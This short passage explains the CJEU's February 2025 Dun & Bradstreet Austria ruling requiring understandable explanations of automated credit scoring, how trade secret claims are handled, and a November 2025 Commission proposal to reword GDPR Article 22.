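In February 2025 the CJEU ruled further on explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, after a woman was refused a cheap phone contract because of her credit score. The company had to explain, in terms she could understand, which of her data it had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed, which would make the exceptions easier to use.
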